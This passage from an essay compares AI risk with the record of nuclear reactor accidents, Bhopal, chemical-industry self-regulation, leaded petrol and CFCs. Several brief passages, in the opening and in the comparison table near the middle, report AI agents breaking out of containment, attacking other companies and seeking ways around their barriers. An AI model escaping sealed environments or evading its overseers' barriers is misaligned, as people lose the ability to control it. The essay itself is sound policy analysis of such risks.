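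Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is understaffed and has close social ties to AI companies, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The government supervisors who work inside some banks, to whom Amodei had compared embedded evaluators, don't need the bank's permission to be there. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) concedes that there are still no standards for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them.

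Even observers without legal powers could shorten the delay before the public learns of an incident. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, write that agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, and that the company gave a public account only at the end of July, after the agents had attacked other companies. An inspector working on site might have noticed in May.

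### Who pays for an accident

Since 1957, the Price-Anderson Act has governed liability for reactor accidents in the United States. Owners must carry about $500 million of private insurance for each plant site. If an accident costs more, the owners of all large reactors must contribute up to about $160 million per reactor, for a total of roughly $16 billion. The law caps the industry's liability at this amount. Kierans and colleagues point out that the cap guarantees quick compensation but does not limit the damage an accident could do.

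The shared fund gives every nuclear operator a financial reason to care about safety at its competitors' plants. Frontier AI developers have no such arrangement, and no American law requires them to carry insurance against a catastrophe or to pay for each other's accidents.

AI companies can still face ordinary lawsuits, and Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards may already matter in those cases. In 1932, an American court found a tugboat owner negligent for not having a working radio, even though many other tugboats had none. A radio was cheap compared with the cargo it could have saved. By the same reasoning, an AI company that skipped a cheap and well-known precaution could not defend itself by showing that its rivals skipped it too.

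Kierans and colleagues would also copy the rule that a nuclear operator is liable for harm done by others if it failed to provide adequate security. They suggest that a federal body could certify AI companies' safety practices, with a cap on liability to encourage companies to take part. A cap might attract developers, but it would also reduce what they stand to lose. Even unlimited liability would have little effect on existential risk, because no one could sue a developer after a catastrophe that killed everyone.

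### Can these rules work for AI?

Regulators could set strict rules for AI before reliable risk estimates exist. American regulators licensed power reactors for well over a decade before the first comprehensive study of accident probabilities appeared in 1975. They made applicants show that a plant could withstand a list of specified accidents, and they required wide safety margins. AI regulators could start in the same way, by requiring sealed test environments and safeguards that stay on during internal use. They can check whether a filter is on without knowing the probability of an accident.

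For an AI that might deceive its testers, though, nobody knows which accidents to put on the list. Developers may be unable to prove such a system safe, in which case a strict licensing rule would amount to a ban. Yudkowsky and Soares would welcome a ban, but people who think AI accidents will stay isolated would see it as a very large sacrifice to avoid a danger that nobody has demonstrated.

Software also spreads more easily than reactor fuel. An article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* argues that the differences between AI and nuclear technology matter more than the similarities, because tens of companies in many countries develop AI. Spreading AI further has strong commercial support. *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (Scott, 2026) reports that more than 270 companies and organisations had signed a letter supporting open-weight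 models by August 2026.

Defenders of licensing can reply that training the most capable models still takes large data centres, which governments can find and inspect. This would let governments control the first system with a dangerous ability. But open-weight models have trailed the leading models by 3 to 12 months, so licensing only the leading models would mostly delay the spread of that ability. To do more, a licence would also have to cover the release of open-weight models, which many of the letter's signatories would oppose.

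People have feared since the nuclear industry began that regulation would cost too much. In 1955 Willard Libby, an American atomic energy commissioner, worried that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation", according to DailyAI. American reactors did become far more expensive, but regulation was only part of the reason. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) attributes over half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" costs such as supervising workers. Some of that extra supervision may have been a response to safety rules, so the two causes are hard to separate.

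Slower construction probably also led to more deaths. Kharecha and Hansen (2013), in *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power*, estimated that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution by replacing fossil fuels. Reactors that went unbuilt because of excessive rules could have prevented more. Delaying AI could likewise delay new medicines. Strict licensing would also favour large companies that can afford the paperwork, leaving fewer independent developers.

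Whether strict rules are worth these drawbacks depends on the kind of accident they would prevent. If AI can cause only isolated accidents, rules as strict as those for reactors might do more harm than good in many uses. If it can cause an existential catastrophe, such rules are easier to justify, because people can recover from a delay but not from the catastrophe. This is a reason to apply the strictest rules only to the most capable systems. OpenAI's leaders proposed something similar in 2023, when they called for an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Quartz reported that they wanted to exempt models below a certain level of capability from licences and audits.

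An international agency would be needed because one country's rules don't bind its rivals. Reactor safety is not much of a model for this, because it depends mainly on national regulators, and the International Atomic Energy Agency cannot close an unsafe plant. This has worked tolerably well because reactor accidents mostly hurt the country that allowed them, so governments have a motive to prevent them. The same motive could lead governments to regulate AI systems that run their own hospitals or power grids. That motive would be much weaker for an AI that could escape and do most of its damage abroad, especially if a government believed strict rules would make it lose the race.

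A large country could still influence foreign developers by requiring a licence from anyone who wants to sell there. But this would give it no control over a military project, or over a company that keeps its best model for its own use.

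## What the record of nuclear power shows

The record of nuclear power partly supports both people who want strict rules for AI and people who expect AI accidents to stay isolated. Rules and engineering explain much of why bad accidents have been rare, but they can't explain why Chernobyl, where both failed, did not become a global catastrophe.

### How a reactor stays steady

Operators use control rods, which absorb neutrons, to keep k at 1, where k is the ratio of neutrons in one generation to neutrons in the previous one. They push the rods in to lower k and pull them out to raise it.

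The late neutrons that give operators time to react come from the fragments of split atoms. One fragment, bromine-87, has a half-life of about 55 seconds, and its decay sometimes leads to the release of a neutron. The late neutrons from uranium-235 appear on average about 13 seconds after the fission. Although they are few, they lengthen the average neutron generation from about a ten-thousandth of a second to nearly a tenth of a second.

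Negative feedback helps a reactor's operators, because a rise in power sets off changes that push the power back down. With positive feedback, those changes push it up further. Suppose a control rod slips and k rises to 1.001. If each degree of warming lowers k by 0.00002, the power stops growing once the core is 50 degrees hotter. If each degree raises k by the same amount instead, k reaches 1.002 after 50 degrees and keeps climbing. After 275 degrees it passes 1.0065, and the late neutrons no longer hold the reaction back.

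Most Western reactors have strong negative feedback. The water that cools the fuel also slows the neutrons, which makes them more likely to split uranium. If the water boils, the steam slows fewer neutrons and the reaction weakens. The World Nuclear Association, an industry body, reports in *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors* that engineers in Idaho deliberately drove experimental reactors to destruction in the 1950s and 1960s and confirmed that the reaction shut itself down. Commercial fuel also contains too little uranium-235 to explode like a nuclear bomb.

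A reactor keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because the fragments of the split atoms go on decaying. This decay heat starts at about 7% of normal output and falls to 1% after two hours and 0.2% after a week. In a reactor that normally produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, 1% is enough to boil away more than 40 tonnes of water an hour. At both Three Mile Island and Fukushima, the chain reaction had already stopped when the fuel melted.

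### Three Mile Island, 1979

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to a Pennsylvania reactor's steam generators stopped. The turbine and the reactor shut down automatically. Backup pumps should have taken over, but workers had left both backup lines closed, according to the NRC's *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979).

Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, and a relief valve opened. It should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and the control room instruments indicated that it was shut. Cooling water escaped as steam. The reactor had no gauge for the water level around the core, so the operators relied on the level in a connected tank. That level was rising, so they decided there was too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. Later they switched off the main coolant pumps, which had begun to vibrate. The core overheated, and about half of it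 melted.

During the Three Mile Island accident, a valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, an account by the local watchdog group Three Mile Island Alert, lists three ways the accident could have stayed minor. The valve could have closed, the operators could have noticed it was open and shut the backup valve, or they could have left the emergency pumps running.

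The remaining barriers, the steel reactor vessel and the containment building, held. The molten material penetrated only 15 millimetres into the bottom of the vessel before it solidified. Most of the radioactive material that escaped the fuel stuck to surfaces inside the plant or dissolved in water, and the containment building held back nearly all the rest. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* puts the average dose to the two million people nearby at about a sixth of a chest X-ray. Nobody died, and studies found no detectable effect on health.

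### Chernobyl, 1986

The Chernobyl reactor had no containment building. It used graphite to slow the neutrons, so the water mainly cooled the fuel and absorbed some neutrons. When the water turned to steam, it absorbed fewer neutrons and the reaction sped up, which could create positive feedback.

On the night of 26 April 1986, the operators at Chernobyl were testing whether the turbine could briefly power the cooling pumps as it slowed down. The reactor's power had fallen far too low, and they had pulled out nearly all the control rods to keep the reactor running. They had also disabled several safety systems. During the test the flow of water dropped, more of it boiled, and power began to rise. Someone pressed the emergency shutdown button, but the rods had graphite sections at their ends, which briefly strengthened the reaction at the bottom of the core as the rods went in. Within seconds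 the power surged far beyond its normal maximum, and explosions tore the reactor open.

At least 5% of the radioactive material in Chernobyl's reactor core escaped, most of it within ten days. Soviet officials admitted the accident only after sensors at a Swedish plant had detected it, and in the meantime children drank milk contaminated with iodine-131. *Health effects on humans* (Little, 2026) reports that the authorities evacuated 116,000 people in 1986 and moved about 220,000 more in later years. About 530,000 people worked on the emergency response and clean-up. Time and distance also reduced the harm, because half of any amount of iodine-131 decays every eight days and the fallout that travelled far became very thin.

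The Chernobyl accident killed two workers immediately, and 28 more people died of radiation sickness within months. The best-documented later effect is thyroid cancer. *État des connaissances sur les conséquences sanitaires des accidents nucléaires de Tchernobyl* (2026), from the French nuclear safety authority ASNR, cites a United Nations committee's count of about 20,000 cases by 2015 among people who were under 18 when the accident happened. The committee attributed about 5,000 of these to radiation, though the true share could be anywhere from 7% to 50%. Thyroid cancer is usually curable, and 15 of the patients had died by 2005.

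Estimates of the total death toll differ enormously:

- Our World in Data's *What was the death toll from Chernobyl and Fukushima?* gives a best guess of 300 to 500.
- The Chernobyl Forum (2005), a group of United Nations agencies and governments, projected up to several thousand fatal cancers among the most exposed people.
- Aytbaev, Grigoriev and colleagues (2020) put the range of credible estimates at 4,000 to 60,000.
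- The Ecologist's *Chernobyl* cites studies that go as high as 93,000 for the whole of Europe.

Most of the disagreement is about very small doses. According to Little, the doses that people across Europe received by 2005 add up to 445,000 sieverts. A common assumption is that radiation causes about one fatal cancer for every 20 sieverts, however thinly the dose is spread, which would mean about 22,000 deaths. If tiny doses do no harm, most of those deaths would never happen. Counting cancer patients can't settle the question because the predicted increase is so small. ASNR cites a projection of about 41,000 extra cases in Europe by 2065, or about 0.01% of all the cancers expected in that period.

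Even by the highest of these estimates, Chernobyl was a grave regional disaster that people could recover from, so it fits the definition of an isolated accident.

### Fukushima, 2011

On 11 March 2011, a huge earthquake struck off the coast of Japan, and the three running reactors at Fukushima Daiichi shut down automatically. Backup generators powered the cooling for about an hour, until the tsunami caused by the earthquake flooded the generators. All three cores largely melted within two or three days. Hydrogen explosions followed, and radioactive material escaped through damaged containment. This was a common-cause failure, because one tsunami disabled the cooling of all three reactors.

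Chernobyl released about 15 times as much iodine-131 as Fukushima and more than 8 times as much caesium-137, which contaminates land for decades. Fukushima's containment was damaged but still held back part of the radioactive material. Japanese officials also extended the evacuation zone from a radius of 3 kilometres to 10 and then 20 while the accident was still unfolding.

No one died of radiation sickness at Fukushima, though in 2018 the Japanese government attributed one worker's death from lung cancer to radiation. The evacuation did far more harm. By September 2020, the official count of deaths from its stress and disruption had reached 2,313, although the effects of the tsunami are hard to separate out. Deaths among elderly people evacuated from nursing care rose by 50 to 200%, according to Little. Nobody knows how many people would have died if everyone had stayed. Suddenly switching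 off an AI system that hospitals depended on could also do more harm than the fault that prompted it.

### Accident rates and the forecast of 1975

Commercial reactors have now run for a combined total of more than 20,000 years. The number of core-damage accidents in that time depends on what one counts. *How safe is nuclear power?* (Rose and Sweeting, 2016) counts four in power reactors up to the end of 2011: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima (treated as a single accident), and a lesser-known one in Scotland in 1967. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* counts ten by including experimental reactors.

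The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, also known as WASH-1400, had forecast a much lower rate:

| Source | Core-damage accidents | Reactor-years | Frequency per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor Safety Study (forecast) | – | – | 1 in 20,000 |
| Rose and Sweeting | 4 | 14,766 | 1 in 3,700 |
| Visualizing Energy | 10 | 19,000 | 1 in 1,900 |

Four accidents are too few to estimate the accident rate precisely. In *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, Rose and Sweeting give a 95% range for the rate of 1 in 1,442 to 1 in 13,548, and even this range excludes the forecast. If the forecast rate had applied to every reactor in the world, the chance of four or more accidents by 2011 would have been below 1%.

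But the Reactor Safety Study examined typical American reactors, and only one of the four accidents was American. The United States had accumulated about 3,700 reactor-years by 2011. Even if the forecast rate was right, the chance of at least one accident in that time was about 17%. The worldwide record is therefore strong evidence against applying the forecast to all reactors, but the American record provides little evidence on whether the forecast was wrong for the reactors it covered.

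Rose and Sweeting expected about three more core melts worldwide within 25 years. None has occurred in the more than 5,000 reactor-years since Fukushima. At the rate they estimated, there would be about a one-in-four chance of a gap that long, so it is only weak evidence that reactors have become safer. Adding those years to their count lowers the frequency to about one core melt per 5,000 reactor-years.

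Averaging over seven decades may overstate today's risk. Visualizing Energy notes that most of the ten accidents it lists happened early, many of them in experimental reactors, and that designs, training and regulation have improved since. But the evidence that the industry has learned from experience is mixed. In one of the two datasets that Rose and Sweeting used, the yearly chance of an incident or accident per reactor fell from 1% in 1963 to 0.4% in 2010, while the other showed no clear improvement.

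The World Nuclear Association says the calculated rate of core damage is about one per million reactor-years for the best plants operating today. That figure may be right, but 20,000 reactor-years of experience are far too few to check it.

### Averages and worst cases

*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) measures accidents by cost rather than by core damage. Among those costing at least $20 million, the median cost fell after Three Mile Island, from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards. But the worst accidents became a larger part of the total cost. Fukushima alone accounts for nearly 60% of the cost of all 174 events in the data.

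In one model of nuclear accidents after 1980, accidents above a given cost are only about three and a half times as common as accidents above ten times that cost. When costs follow this pattern, a long list of small accidents gives little idea of how bad the worst will be.

An earlier paper estimated a 50% chance of another accident as costly as Fukushima within 50 years. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (2016), by the same three authors, used 216 events and revised the 50 years to between 60 and 150. Such a large change within a year shows how uncertain these forecasts are.

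Specialists in reactor risk calculations object to comparing their results with the whole accident record, because many of the calculations cover only normal operation or faults that start inside the plant, which excludes floods and earthquakes. This defends the method, but anyone who treats such a figure as the total risk will still underestimate it. Others say that past rates can't predict the future because reactors differ and the industry changes after every accident. Wheatley and colleagues reply that insurers face the same difficulty and still find stable patterns.

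Nuclear power looks very safe when judged by deaths per unit of electricity. According to Our World in Data's *Nuclear Energy* (2020), coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, mostly through air pollution, while nuclear power causes about 0.03. A terawatt-hour is roughly what 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year. The nuclear figure includes an estimated 433 deaths from Chernobyl. If Chernobyl's eventual toll were 60,000, the rate would rise to about 0.7, still far below coal's.

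Most deaths from coal resulted from the normal operation of power plants. Comparing AI with nuclear power only by their accidents could likewise miss harm from AI systems that do exactly what their owners want.

An average death rate can reveal little about the worst case. Hydropower's rate is about 1.3 deaths per terawatt-hour, almost entirely because of one dam failure in China in 1975, which killed about 171,000 people. Without that failure the rate would be 0.04, close to nuclear power's. Based on their record in 1974, dams would have seemed far safer than they turned out to be. AI's record is much shorter, and it comes from systems weaker than the ones people worry about.

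### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

The sociologist Charles Perrow drew a more pessimistic lesson from Three Mile Island. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that serious accidents are inevitable, even if rare, in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity lets faults combine in ways that nobody planned for or can quickly understand. Tight coupling means that one step follows another too quickly for people to stop and think. A university is complex, but it has enough slack that confusion rarely turns into disaster. Perrow thought that reactors were both complex and tightly coupled.

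At Three Mile Island, closed backup lines, a stuck valve and a misleading instrument were each manageable, but together they led trained operators to cut off water that the core needed. Perrow warned that more safety devices might not help, because each adds parts that can fail or mislead, and he recommended abandoning nuclear power.

A rival school, led by Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and their colleagues, studied organisations that run dangerous systems with remarkably few accidents: aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a Californian nuclear plant. They found that people in these organisations trained constantly, checked one another's work and reported small errors without fear of punishment. In an emergency, whoever knew most about the problem made the decisions, regardless of rank.

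The two schools disagree less than they seem to. Perrow claimed that an accident will happen eventually, while his rivals explained how an organisation can make accidents rare. A plant that melts down once in 100,000 years would fit both views. Perrow's claim is also hard to refute, because supporters can always answer that not enough time has passed.

Rose and Sweeting think their results support Perrow's theory. Accidents were more frequent than forecast, as one would expect if engineers can't foresee every combination of faults. But their frequency doesn't show that no organisation could have prevented them. Fukushima fits the theory rather badly, because a flood is a simple cause and the owners could have put the backup generators on higher ground.

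AI agents that act within seconds, through software that few people fully understand, have both of Perrow's dangerous features. AI companies may also find it hard to copy the reliable organisations. An aircraft carrier's crew can rehearse the same operations for years with much the same aircraft, but leading AI developers replace their models every few months, so staff who have learned how one model fails may have to start again with the next.

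### When physicists doubted the physics

In the reactor accidents, engineers understood the basic physics but misjudged the equipment or the people. The physics was in doubt twice in the history of nuclear weapons.

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the fear that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, which troubled Arthur Compton. The bomb's heat could make nitrogen nuclei fuse, which would release more heat. If the burning air gained energy faster than it lost it, the reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere.

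Teller's colleagues calculated that the air would lose energy, mainly as radiation, faster than nitrogen reactions could release it. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a 1946 report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*. They found that the losses were larger even under pessimistic assumptions about how easily nitrogen would react. They still recommended further work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

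The mathematician Richard Hamming later recalled that a colleague had asked him to check the arithmetic shortly before the first nuclear test. Hamming found no mistake, but he could not vouch for the formulas describing how oxygen and nitrogen would react, since nobody had done experiments at such high energies.

The bomb did not ignite the atmosphere, but physicists overlooked a different reaction in a test eight years later. On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected an explosion of about 6 megatons and got 15. They knew that the lithium-6 in the fuel would produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily, but assumed that the lithium-7 would contribute almost nothing. The explosion's very fast neutrons made the lithium-7 produce tritium too. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing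 boat. All 23 of the boat's crew fell ill, and one died.

An example with invented numbers shows how much Polborn's worry about choosing the wrong model can matter. Suppose the calculated risk of disaster is one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the calculation rests on a mistake that rechecking the arithmetic would not catch, like the one about lithium-7. If the risk in that case is 1 in 100, the overall risk is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the calculated figure.

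The designers of Castle Bravo could learn from their mistake because the bomb contained a limited amount of fuel. A similar mistake about whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere would have killed everyone. But physicists had calculated that the atmosphere would not ignite even on pessimistic assumptions, and AI developers have no comparable calculation.

### What limited the harm, and whether AI has it

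The causes that kept reactor accidents limited are only partly present in AI:

| What limited the harm | In reactors | In AI |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed amount of material | Fallout thins out with distance and decays | Absent: copies of a model work equally well anywhere and do not decay |
| Negative feedback | Slows the reaction in most designs, but not at Chernobyl | No known equivalent, and AI that improves AI would be positive feedback |
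| Containment | Worked at Three Mile Island, partly worked at Fukushima, absent at Chernobyl | Partly present: sealed test environments exist, but agents have got out of them |
| Fixed sites | People know where the danger is and can leave | Present for large data centres, absent for models that people can download |
| Few operators | A few hundred commercial reactors, all known to governments | Present for the most capable models, absent for open-weight ones |
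| No aims of its own | A reactor cannot look for a way around its barriers | Uncertain: some agents have done so in pursuit of a task |

Chernobyl suggests that the physical limits of reactors have mattered more than safety measures in preventing a global catastrophe. The plant operated with about as few safety measures as commercial nuclear power has ever had. The reactor had no containment building, and in the conditions that led to the accident, a rise in power caused a further rise. The operators had switched off safety systems, and the government hid the accident at first. The accident still did not threaten humanity, because a single reactor holds a limited amount of radioactive material and cannot make more reactors.

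Containment, negative feedback and careful operators explain why Three Mile Island killed nobody while Chernobyl killed at least dozens. These safeguards come mostly from good engineering and strict licensing, and AI developers could adopt some equivalents. But physical limits, not these safeguards, kept even the worst reactor accident regional. No regulator had to impose those limits, and they don't apply to software that can copy itself.

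The comparison works better for AI systems with limited physical reach. If an AI runs the pumps at one chemical plant and can't send commands anywhere else, a fault could kill workers and neighbours, but the fault would be confined to that plant, much as a reactor accident is.

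## What the record of chemical plants, products and weapons shows

Chemical companies have often handled very dangerous substances under much lighter supervision than reactor owners face, so their history is a closer comparison for AGI developers with minimal safety measures. That history also includes kinds of harm that nuclear power has hardly caused. Some of the worst chemical damage came from products that worked as their makers intended, and some came from weapons.

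### Bhopal, 1984

The chemical industry's deadliest accident happened at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, an Indian city of about a million people. An Indian subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide ran the plant, which at first only mixed ingredients from abroad. *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath* (Broughton, 2005) explains that competition pushed the subsidiary into making the ingredients itself, on a site zoned for light industry. One ingredient was methyl isocyanate (MIC), a poisonous liquid that boils at 39°C and reacts strongly with water.

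The plant kept tens of tonnes of MIC in large tanks. According to *The export of hazardous industries in 2015*, big German and Japanese chemical companies would not store it that way. Other manufacturers later made the same pesticide without MIC, though at a higher cost.

By 1984 crop failures had left Indian farmers with little money for pesticides, and the plant was running at a quarter of its capacity. The company tried to sell it, found no buyer, and planned to dismantle key units and ship them to another country. Meanwhile, managers cut staff, training and maintenance. A poisonous gas had killed one worker in 1981, and several leaks had injured others since. Broughton writes that the local government knew about the safety problems but was reluctant to put more costs on a struggling employer.

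Late on 2 December, about a tonne of water got into a tank that held some 40 tonnes of MIC. The reaction heated the liquid, and the hotter it became, the faster it reacted. An operator noticed rising pressure at about 11 p.m. The temperature reached about 200°C. At around 1 a.m. a safety valve gave way, and the gas drifted over the neighbourhoods next to the plant, where people were asleep.

The plant had equipment for this kind of emergency:

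| Safeguard | Purpose | Condition that night |
|---|---|---|
| Refrigeration | Keep the MIC cold, so that it would react slowly | Off for months, its coolant drained for use elsewhere |
| Scrubber | Neutralise escaping gas with caustic soda | Switched off |
| Flare tower | Burn any gas that got past the scrubber | Out of service, with a pipe missing |
| Tank gauges | Warn the operators | Unreliable |
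| Public siren | Warn the neighbours | Workers silenced it soon after it started |

Broughton reports that the flare had been out of use for three months, while ARIA, a French government database of industrial accidents, lists only a few days. The scrubber and the flare were also too small for a leak of this size, so colder or smaller tanks would probably have helped most.

Most of these gaps existed because the company was trying to save money at a plant it no longer wanted. Bhopal was therefore a common-cause failure, even though no flood or earthquake was involved. Charles Perrow did not count it as a normal accident, because ordinary neglect is enough to explain it.

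Union Carbide has always blamed a saboteur for letting water into the tank. Broughton reports that many independent sources have disputed this, and the Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Lessons Learned Database* leaves the question open. The answer makes little difference to the case for safeguards, because a cold tank would have slowed the reaction however the water got in.

Nobody knows how many people died, partly because many victims lived in a shanty town whose population was unknown. An early official count was 2,153, and Broughton gives 3,800 immediate deaths. Official records now list 5,295, according to Chemistry World's *Indian supreme court ruling effectively ends Bhopal compensation claims from Dow*. Outlook India's *40 Years Since Bhopal Gas Tragedy* reports 15,342 deaths according to the state government and 19,417 according to survivors' organisations. Amnesty International's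 *Bhopal* (2024) puts the toll at up to 10,000 in the first three days and more than 22,000 in all. These figures cover different periods, but even the lowest is far above Chernobyl's death toll in the first months.

In 1989 Union Carbide settled with the Indian government for $470 million, or about $820 for each of the 570,000 people exposed to the gas at Bhopal. The company's share price rose 7% on the news. Broughton notes that if it had paid victims at the rate American courts were awarding to asbestos victims, it would have owed more than the $10 billion it was worth and insured for. A developer's commercial incentive to be safe therefore depends on who the victims are and where they can sue.

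Models of an AI race mostly describe developers that still hope to win. Bhopal suggests a different danger from a developer that has given up on winning but keeps its system running. An AI company short of money might keep selling access to an old AGI after dismissing the people who monitored it. Even though the company would no longer gain a market advantage from recklessness, it would have no financial incentive to be careful.

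Bhopal was still an isolated accident. The gas stopped escaping after about two hours, and the wind thinned what was already in the air. Very weak safeguards let thousands of people die, but the amount of poison in one tank limited the harm.

### Laws after the accidents

European governments had begun to act before Bhopal. In 1974 a makeshift pipe burst at a chemical works in Flixborough, England, and the explosion killed 28 people. Two years later a plant near Seveso in Italy released a cloud of dioxin, a long-lasting poison, over nearby towns. The European Community's Seveso Directive of 1982 required companies with large stocks of dangerous chemicals to identify what could go wrong, plan for emergencies and inform people living nearby.

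The United States followed with its own rules after Bhopal and a 1985 leak at a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia. A 1986 right-to-know law requires companies to tell local emergency planners what chemicals they store and to report their toxic emissions to a public register. Process-safety rules from 1992 require companies to analyse how a dangerous process could fail, keep safety equipment in working order, and review changes before making them. These process-safety rules apply to any site with more than 250 pounds of MIC, and the tank at Bhopal held over 300 times that amount.

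India passed an Environment Protection Act in 1986 and strengthened its factory law in 1987, as *Establishing the National Institute for Research in Environmental Health, India* records. Broughton found in 2005 that economic growth had usually taken priority over the new rules.

No chemical plant accident since Bhopal has been as deadly, though explosions of badly stored chemicals killed 173 people in the Chinese port of Tianjin in 2015 and more than 200 in Beirut in 2020. The laws probably helped prevent another accident on Bhopal's scale, but companies also had their own reasons to keep less MIC after seeing the harm it could do.

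These rules are milder than reactor licensing, since they mostly let a company operate as long as it finds, controls and discloses its hazards. That may make them easier to copy for AI. But they depend on lists of which substances are dangerous and in what quantity. Regulators can measure how much computing power a developer used to train a model, but this is a much poorer guide to danger than the weight of MIC in a tank.

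### What voluntary promises achieved

American chemical companies also made their own promises. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and polls showed that most people did not distinguish between companies. The industry's main trade association responded with a programme called Responsible Care, which all members had to join. Although it contained more than 100 management practices, each company set its own targets and graded its own progress, an approach one board member described as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

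In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether this worked. They used ten years of data from the public register of toxic emissions, covering 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that level. Then they compared members with non-members.

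Companies that polluted more than similar companies were more likely to be members of the programme. After joining, members improved no faster than non-members, and in some calculations they improved more slowly. The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise great progress that the programme had not caused.

King and Lenox are cautious about the claim that members did worse. The difference was no longer statistically significant when they compared each company only with its own past, and members may simply have reported their emissions more carefully. But *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), a later study that used a different method, found that membership raised a plant's weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme.

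The same two economists reached a much more favourable result on accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. A second method gave an estimate of only 0.66 accidents a year per 100 plants. The larger estimate relies on the assumption that pressure from pollution regulators affected accidents only by making companies join. That is doubtful, since a company under such pressure might also do more safety maintenance, such as repairing valves.

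If both results are right, the likely reason is that an explosion wrecks a company's own plant and makes the news, while routine emissions mostly harm other people and attract little notice. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company also hurt its competitors, more so after a major industry crisis and less so once the industry had a body to regulate itself. Voluntary AI standards might similarly be better at preventing embarrassing public failures than harm that outsiders can't see.

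Outside inspection does not seem to have solved the problem. From 2005 the Responsible Care programme required members to have independent auditors certify them. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found that certification had no significant effect on accidents, and *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found none on emissions. One possible reason is that members could choose their own auditors, as von Knebel reports in *Responsible Care & Security Code (ACC)*, a case study written to inform AI standards. AI companies also choose who evaluates them.

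King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the American nuclear industry's own safety body, which twice passed its findings about a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In one case the commission ordered a shutdown. AI developers' voluntary promises have no such backing from a regulator. Von Knebel is more hopeful. Because Responsible Care became stricter over time, he suggests that weak AI standards might be worth starting with, but he warns that they could create a false sense of security.

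### Leaded petrol and CFCs

Lead in petrol harmed far more people than the Bhopal gas leak did, through normal use and without any plant failing. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking, a fault in which fuel burns at the wrong moment. Alcohol also worked, but a company could not patent it. Public health scientists warned about the lead in 1922, before the fuel went on sale. In 1924 five workers at a New Jersey refinery died after the compound made them delirious. Sales stopped, then resumed after an official committee found no good reason for a ban.

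The committee had asked for more research, and for the next four decades the industry paid for most of it. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that Americans had about a hundred times the natural amount of lead in their bodies. In 1979 the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman showed that children with more lead in their teeth scored lower on intelligence tests. By then American regulators had started to reduce the lead in petrol, partly because it ruined the catalytic converters that new cars needed. The average lead level in Americans' blood fell by more than three-quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990.

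Leaded fuel caused structural harm by the strict test. A refiner that stopped adding lead on its own would have sold a worse or more expensive fuel, and its customers' children would still have breathed the lead from other cars. This is a precedent for the claim that competition can do lasting damage through products that nobody designed to hurt people, but a weaker one for a gradual loss of human control, because governments always had the power to ban lead.

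Midgley also helped to develop CFCs, gases used in refrigerators from around 1930 and later in spray cans. They were much safer than the gases in earlier refrigerators, which could poison a family if they leaked. CFCs do not burn and are barely toxic, so they would have passed any ordinary safety test.

The same stability made CFCs dangerous, because they last long enough to drift up to the ozone layer, which blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. There the light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom destroys an ozone molecule and comes out of the reaction unchanged, so it can destroy many thousands more. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted this in 1974. In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by more than a third each spring, and measurements over the next few years confirmed that chlorine from CFCs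 was the cause.

| | Leaded petrol | CFCs |
|---|---|---|
| On sale | 1923 | About 1930 |
| First serious warning | 1922 | 1974 |
| Strong proof | 1965 to 1979 | 1985 to 1988 |
| First major limits | Mid-1970s | 1978, on American spray cans |
| Phase-out | 1996 in American road vehicles, 2021 worldwide | 1996 in rich countries, 2010 in the rest |

Governments acted on CFCs much faster once they had a warning, but the harm had been building for over forty years before anyone thought to look for it. Testing a new AGI in isolation could miss this kind of damage, which appears only when very many copies are in use.

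### Why the Montreal Protocol worked

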